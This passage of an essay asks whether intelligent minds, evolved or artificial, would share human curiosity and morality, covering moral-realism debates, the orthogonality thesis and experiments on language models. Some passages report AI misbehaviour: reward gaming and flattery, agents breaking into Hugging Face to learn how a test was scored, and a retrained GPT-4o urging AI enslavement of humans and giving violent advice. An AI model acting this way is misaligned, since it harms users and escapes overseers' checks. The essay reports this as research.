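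Realists believe that there are moral truths independent of all these attitudes, so they have to explain how selection is related to those truths. If there is no relation, Street says, our situation is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which will get there only by luck. If selection had shaped our answers to ten yes-or-no moral questions in a way unrelated to the truth, and each answer had an even chance of being right, the chance of at least nine correct answers would be 11 in 1,024, or about 1 per cent.

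Another possibility is that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks there is a better one. On her account, ancestors who felt they should look after their children did so, and more of those children survived, whether or not the feeling was correct. This hypothesis also explains attitudes that many people now consider wrong, such as prejudice against outsiders. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that evolution led people towards moral truths, arguing that the three main objections to it fail.

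Realists can also reply that people have corrected their inherited values by reasoning. Street answers that we can judge a value only by comparing it with other values and with the facts, so if most of our inherited values were wrong, we have been using bad values to judge bad values. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would say that we can recognise the principle of impartiality directly, without deriving it from inherited values. But a person who had worked the principle out from inherited sympathy would find it just as obvious, so we can't tell from its obviousness whether Street is right or they are.

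Another reply relies on a third factor that links selection to moral truth. Enoch (2010) argues that if survival is good, selection will tend to make creatures value something good, even though it favours survival for reasons unrelated to goodness. Moral truth and our values could then agree without either having caused the other. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, also argues that realists can escape the dilemma, by accepting one side if a particular claim about what is good is true and the other side if it is false.

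The obvious objection to the third-factor reply is that it assumes a value selection would have given us anyway. An intelligent lion could assume that it is good for a male to spread his own line, and conclude that lions' attitudes to killing cubs were mostly correct. Realists can answer that we always have to assume something when we defend our abilities; for example, we can't check our eyesight without relying on our senses. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a course handout, describes a related response, which is that if Street's argument refutes realism about reasons to act, it also refutes realism about reasons to believe, which is much harder to give up.

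The third-factor reply may save moral realism, but it does little to show that other minds would be moral. At best, it explains how evolved creatures could be right that their survival is good. They could know that without knowing that our survival is good too. If Street is right, there are no moral truths independent of what creatures value, so species with different values could all reason perfectly and still disagree about morality.

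### Would an intelligent mind question its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how people use the orthogonality thesis in warnings about AI. They say the usual argument has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept each premise under a suitable interpretation. But they think the first is about general intelligence like that of humans, who can reflect on their goals, while the second is about mere skill at reaching a given goal. If so, the two premises don't together support the conclusion that AI threatens humanity's existence.

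Müller and Cannon give the example of a computer that plays a board game. A program that knows only the board is harmless. To become dangerous, it has to think about the world outside the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of this wouldn't also wonder whether winning is worth so much. They compare it with an army general, who unlike a foot soldier may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

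The general is a poor example for their purpose, because she gives up the battle in order to win the war, which changes her means but not her goal. Häggström argues that all of a machine's wider thinking could likewise serve one goal. It could consider whether making paperclips is the best thing to do, but it would judge that by how many paperclips would result, so it would usually keep its goal.

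Häggström describes a case in which the machine would change its goal. A more powerful machine, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, reads the first machine's program and threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the first machine adopts the same goal. In return, it promises to make a heap of 10^17 paperclips and look after it. The first machine would agree, but only for the sake of the paperclips.

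Müller and Cannon also ask why a superhuman player of the game Go could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but could not conclude that killing all humans is bad. Häggström answers that intelligent minds avoid false beliefs, so whether the machine would believe this depends on what "bad" means. If it means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim may be false, and if it means "causes suffering", the machine can see that the claim is true and not care.

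This answer assumes that knowing a moral truth wouldn't motivate the machine, and Häggström admits that his reasoning is partly circular for this reason. Müller and Cannon consider the possibility that a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation, but they think anyone who relies on it needs to give a substantial argument for it. The weak form of the orthogonality thesis, however, requires only that such a mind could exist. Unless Müller and Cannon can show that such a mind is impossible, a general ability to reflect doesn't guarantee that a machine will become moral.

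Humans do reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Häggström suggests that this is because people don't know clearly what their final goals are, if they have any. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as the drive to eat, which we don't revise. People also have many conflicting goals, so they can judge one by another. A man who wants both success and a happy family may conclude that he has been working too much.

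Other evolved minds would probably have several conflicting drives too, so they are more likely than a paperclip maker to question what they want. But what they conclude will depend on what they already care about. Sidgwick's superior bee would have a reason to look for a milder way to control the population if she felt some affection for her brothers. Without that affection, she could reason just as well and still see nothing wrong with killing them.

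## Do today's AI systems share human curiosity and morality?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can hold conversations, write programs and solve hard mathematical problems, but they did not evolve. We can therefore use them to see which human traits appear in a system with a different history. In his November 2025 blog post *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares the pressures that shaped animals with those that shape language models.

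Karpathy traces fear, anger and disgust to animals' need to survive in a dangerous world and compete for status and mates. Social animals also had to keep track of friends and enemies. He traces curiosity, fun and play to animals' need to balance exploring against using what they already know.

In pre-training, developers use software to adjust a language model's internal settings so that it better predicts the next word in enormous amounts of human writing. The model can then imitate almost any kind of writer. Developers next set it tasks, such as programming problems, and strengthen whatever behaviour earns a reward. Karpathy thinks this teaches models to guess what a task is testing and collect the reward. Companies also compare versions of a model on many users and keep the ones people like, which he thinks encourages flattery.

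He expects these pressures to produce more uneven abilities than evolution does. An animal that fails badly at any important task may die, but a language model can stay in use even if it miscounts the letters in "strawberry".

Karpathy also discussed the comparison in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes, so it must inherit most of that ability. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they imitate human documents instead, and Karpathy says they are building "ghosts", not animals. Patel objected that evolution mostly gives animals ways of learning rather than knowledge, since three gigabytes of DNA can't specify every connection in a brain. Karpathy replied that pre-training provides both, and that he would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the ability to solve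 problems. Such a system would help researchers study which traits belong to intelligence, but it would still have learned its methods from human writing.

### Copying

A language model that writes "I'd love to know more about that" may have learned only that people write such things. The same doubt applies to every human trait it shows.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose we start out 50 per cent confident that all highly intelligent systems are curious. If they are, a highly intelligent language model will certainly act curious. If they aren't, the model may still have a 90 per cent chance of acting curious, because it copies curious people. Seeing it act curious should then raise our confidence only to 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53 per cent. For a system that had learned nothing from people, the 90 per cent might instead be 20 per cent, and the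 same observation would raise our confidence to 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 83 per cent.

The absence of a trait is more informative than its presence, as it is among humans. If a model trained on millions of documents that discuss curiosity never investigated anything, copying couldn't explain why.

Copying explains what models write about morality especially well. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 short scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. Reasoning alone would be unlikely to produce such a close match. The model had probably learned what people approve of, which it could do without having moral views of its own.

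Studies of conversation also have difficulty distinguishing curiosity from imitation. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) sorts the questions that language models ask their users, and reports that reflective and exploratory ones can encourage people to stay curious. But the study measures only the curiosity that models express in conversation, which a good imitator could produce without ever looking for information on its own.

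### Learning without human examples

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess without copying humans. David Silver and colleagues (2018) gave it the rules but no human games, and it improved by playing against itself. After four hours on thousands of specialised processors, it was stronger than the chess program Stockfish. In a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

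AlphaZero has to explore, because it can't discover a good move that it never considers. When it looks ahead, it gives each possible move the score

Q + cP√N/(1 + n)

and examines the move with the highest score next. Q is the average result of the move so far, and P is the program's first guess at how promising the move is. N is the number of times it has examined moves from this position, n is the number of times it has examined this particular move, and c sets how much exploring counts.

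Suppose c is 1, N is 100 and P is 0.3 for each of two moves. The program has examined the first move 79 times, with an average result of 0.5, so that move's score is 0.5 + 3/80, or about 0.54. It has examined the second only 4 times, with an average of 0.1, so that move's score is 0.1 + 3/5, or 0.7. The program will examine the second move next, although that move's average result is lower.

This formula makes AlphaZero explore, which is one function of human curiosity, without any human examples. But AlphaZero's designers wrote the formula, so the program doesn't show that exploration arises on its own in a learning system.

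AlphaZero acquired some ideas that its designers had not given it. Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that its network represented many concepts human chess players use, such as king safety. This fits Minsky's expectation that different minds will discover the same useful ideas. But nothing about AlphaZero suggests friendship, guilt or a wish for approval, so mastering a difficult game doesn't require them.

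Chess is a poor test of whether a more general intelligence would need social motives, because one player's gain is the other's loss and cooperation could never help AlphaZero win. Language models have a much wider range of abilities, but they may be copying humans, and no system that learned without human examples has yet come close to that range.

### Do language models explore?

Some experiments measure what language models investigate, rather than what they write about curiosity. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) tested models on the video game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to discover new ones. The game has 720 elements to find, but only about one combination in 75 produces anything.

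In 500 attempts, the language model GPT-4o discovered an average of 35 elements, and two smaller models discovered 9 and 25. The 29,493 human players discovered an average of 42. OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, discovered 177. The comparison probably favours the models, since the average player made only about 159 attempts.

Pan and colleagues also looked at how players chose their combinations. People tried elements they had seldom used, but also preferred elements likely to lead to many others. In the game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. Most of the models' choices hardly depended on this potential, but o1's depended on it even more than people's did. Its success may be due partly to copying, because its training data included a great deal about what things are made of, and perhaps some of the many online guides to the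 game.

*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) placed models in simulated households, science laboratories and crafting games, with no task except to explore freely for up to 100 steps. It measured the share of important places, objects and possible actions that each model discovered. Three small models found between 22 and 31 per cent on average, GPT-4.1 found 49 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.5 found 90 per cent.

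They then trained one of the small models, Qwen3-4B, only on completing tasks. Its score for exploring fell from 28.5 to 18.8 per cent. Information may be useful for almost any goal, but training strengthens only behaviour that leads to reward. If the tasks are familiar enough, a model can succeed with fixed habits and never learn to explore.

Adding a reward for exploring also made the model better at completing tasks. Its success rate was 73.9 per cent when trained only on tasks and 77.2 per cent when it also received the exploration reward. Letting the second version explore before it was given its task raised the rate to 79.5 per cent. The gains are modest, but they support the idea that encouraging exploration can help a learner that would otherwise settle into a routine.

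### Noticing what nobody asked about

Human curiosity is partly a response to surprises. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) left complete solutions where language models would find them while working, to test whether the models respond to surprises. In one set of tasks, which used simulated email, notes and calendar apps, the software's instructions mentioned a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". This description appeared in 97.5 per cent of gpt-oss-120b's attempts, but the model used the command in 0.5 per cent.

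The three models did better on tasks that required typing commands into a computer. They came across a file containing the solution in 79 to 81 per cent of attempts, and opened, ran or otherwise used it in 37 to 50 per cent.

The models might have ignored the solutions because they suspected a trap or thought that using them would be cheating. Engländer and colleagues had another model read the written reasoning from attempts where a model saw a solution and didn't use it. The second model found no case of suspicion, and the reasoning usually didn't mention the solution. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model's written reasoning may leave out something that influenced the model. But when the researchers put a solution directly into the instructions, the models used it much more often.

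People overlook surprising things too. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris (1999), about half of the viewers counting basketball passes in a video didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit. Engländer and colleagues didn't give their tasks to people, so we can't tell how much worse the models did than people would have.

The failure also depended on how the researchers set up the models. On the command-line tasks, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11 per cent of attempts when it reasoned only a little, and in 37 per cent when it reasoned at length. Giving models a special tool for editing files made them less likely to investigate. None of the three was among the most capable models of 2026, so the results don't show what the best models would do.

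### Choosing what to learn

The closest test of a drive to learn is to give somebody a free choice and no reason to learn more than necessary. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five language models in a game about brewing potions. Each of the six potions had a hidden recipe of two or four ingredients. In each of 144 rounds, players chose a potion to make and guessed its recipe. They then took a surprise test on all six recipes. The people received no extra payment for learning them.

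| | Correct recipes while choosing freely | Rounds in which the player chose the same potion again | Correct recipes in the surprise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 54% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 53% | 99% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 87% | 93% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 94% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 93% | 16% |

GPT-5 usually found one recipe and kept making the same potion. Its median score on the test was about 17 per cent, which is what a player who knows only one of the six recipes can expect. When Molinaro and colleagues told it to think step by step, it made the right potion 99 per cent of the time but scored only 32 per cent on the test. People failed more often during the game because they kept trying potions they hadn't mastered.

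This behaviour fits Karpathy's account of how developers train models. The game reports a success whenever a player makes the chosen potion, so a system trained to collect rewards would probably keep repeating what works, even when a person might get bored.

Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much more like a person, and learned the recipes better than most people did. It may have copied the way people play such games, or its training may have rewarded thorough exploration. The differences between models make it risky to generalise about AI systems. GPT-5's behaviour is better evidence about intelligence itself, because it discovered a recipe efficiently but did not go on to learn the others. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that any capable mind will want to know more than it needs, although a single game with reasoning turned down is a limited test.

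Amayuelas and colleagues would not call current language models curious, even when they explore widely, because they argue that these systems mostly vary their guesses at random. In their view, a curious system would keep a model of what it was investigating, improve it as it learned, and use it to decide what to look at next. In open-ended investigation, it would also choose for itself what to predict. This definition is demanding, but researchers can look for the mechanism it describes without asking whether a machine feels anything.

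Some AI systems pursue information that nobody asked them to find. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them.

### Consistent preferences

A moral agent needs something more stable than a habit of giving approved answers. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tests whether language models have stable preferences. The researchers asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether the choices fitted a utility function. A utility function gives each outcome a number so that the model always, or nearly always, prefers the outcome with the higher number.

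Random answers wouldn't fit a numerical ranking of outcomes. Suppose a model chooses between apples and pears, pears and plums, and plums and apples by tossing a coin each time. Two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular, such as preferring apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, and no numbers assigned to the fruits could describe them. The model would give circular answers a quarter of the time. With hundreds of outcomes, random answers would contain many such circles.

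Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more consistent preferences. This might be a feature of intelligence in general, since circular preferences harm an agent whatever it wants. Somebody who would pay a penny to swap plums for pears, pears for apples and apples for plums could pay three pence and end up with the same plums. But a more capable model is also better at predicting how a consistent person would answer, so its consistency could come from copying people.

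The test may also make small accidental leanings look like firm values, because a model that has to choose one of two outcomes can't answer that they are equally good. The answers are statements about imaginary cases, and a model may behave differently when it can act in a real one.

Consistency would not make the preferences moral, since a machine that always preferred more paperclips to fewer would also be consistent. GPT-4o's choices implied that human lives in some countries were worth more than in others, which most people would consider a serious moral fault.

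### Narrow training and bad conduct

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) accidentally changed a model's behaviour, as they report in the *Nature* article *Training large language models on narrow tasks*. They further trained GPT-4o on examples in which the model supplied code with security flaws without warning the user. According to a summary by Nature Asia (2026), the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave bad answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. In some answers, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave violent advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

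In an earlier version of the work, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the broad change didn't occur when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as teaching a class about security. Learning to write insecure code was therefore not enough to cause the change, which depended on the model learning to harm somebody who had asked for help.

People who secretly sabotage their customers' software are likely to do other bad things, and human writing reflects this. The training may have led the model to imitate such a person. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found some support for this explanation in patterns inside retrained models that corresponded to a badly behaved character. They also largely reversed the change by training a model on a few hundred good examples.

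The change was broad but uneven. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helped predict which questions it would later answer badly. The narrow training therefore seems to have built on tendencies the model already had.

These experiments show that an AI system can behave worse without losing its abilities. After a small amount of retraining, GPT-4o behaved worse but could still write programs and fluent answers. We would expect this if the weak form of the orthogonality thesis is true. The original model behaved well because its developers had trained it to, not because any system with its abilities has to.

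The experiments also show that a model's honesty, kindness and care in programming are connected, since training in one can damage the others. But if the connection comes from human writing, it may reflect how these traits occur together in people, and a mind that had never learned from humans could combine virtues and vices quite differently.

### Similar representations, different motives

AI systems may also resemble one another, or us, in how they represent the world internally. A neural network represents a word or picture as a list of numbers, and things it treats as similar get similar lists. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that these representations are becoming more alike as models improve, even between models trained on text and models trained on pictures. They think this is because the models are all learning about the same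 world.

To test whether language models and vision models represent things in similar ways, Huh and colleagues took about a thousand pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model treated as most similar, then counted how many of those pictures' captions a language model placed among the ten most similar to the original caption. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest agreement was only about 16 per cent. Chance would give about 1 per cent, so the resemblance is real, but most of the neighbours are different. Huh and colleagues left open whether 16 per cent should count as strong agreement.

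Later tests have had mixed results. Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) found a way to convert one text model's representations into another's without having any passage represented by both models, which would be impossible if the two had nothing in common. Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić (2026) found that some ways of measuring similarity give larger networks higher scores for purely statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, models still agreed about which items were close together, but much of the apparent agreement about the overall arrangement disappeared.

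Even when models really do agree, their agreement could have several explanations. They learn about the same world, but they also share much of their training data, and people chose what to photograph and write about. Representations that a model learned from captions are therefore already partly human.

Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) reported a workspace-like structure in a language model. In some theories of the human brain, a workspace is a system that makes one piece of information available to many specialised processes at once. Any large system with many specialised parts might need something similar, so brains and AI systems could plausibly have developed it independently. But having a workspace would not determine which information matters to a system or what the system does with it.

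Similar representations can serve opposite motives. A gamekeeper and a poacher may have equally good mental maps of the same wood and use them to defeat each other. AlphaZero is a clearer case, because the same network plays both White and Black when it practises. It represents the position in the same way for both players, though each is trying to beat the other.
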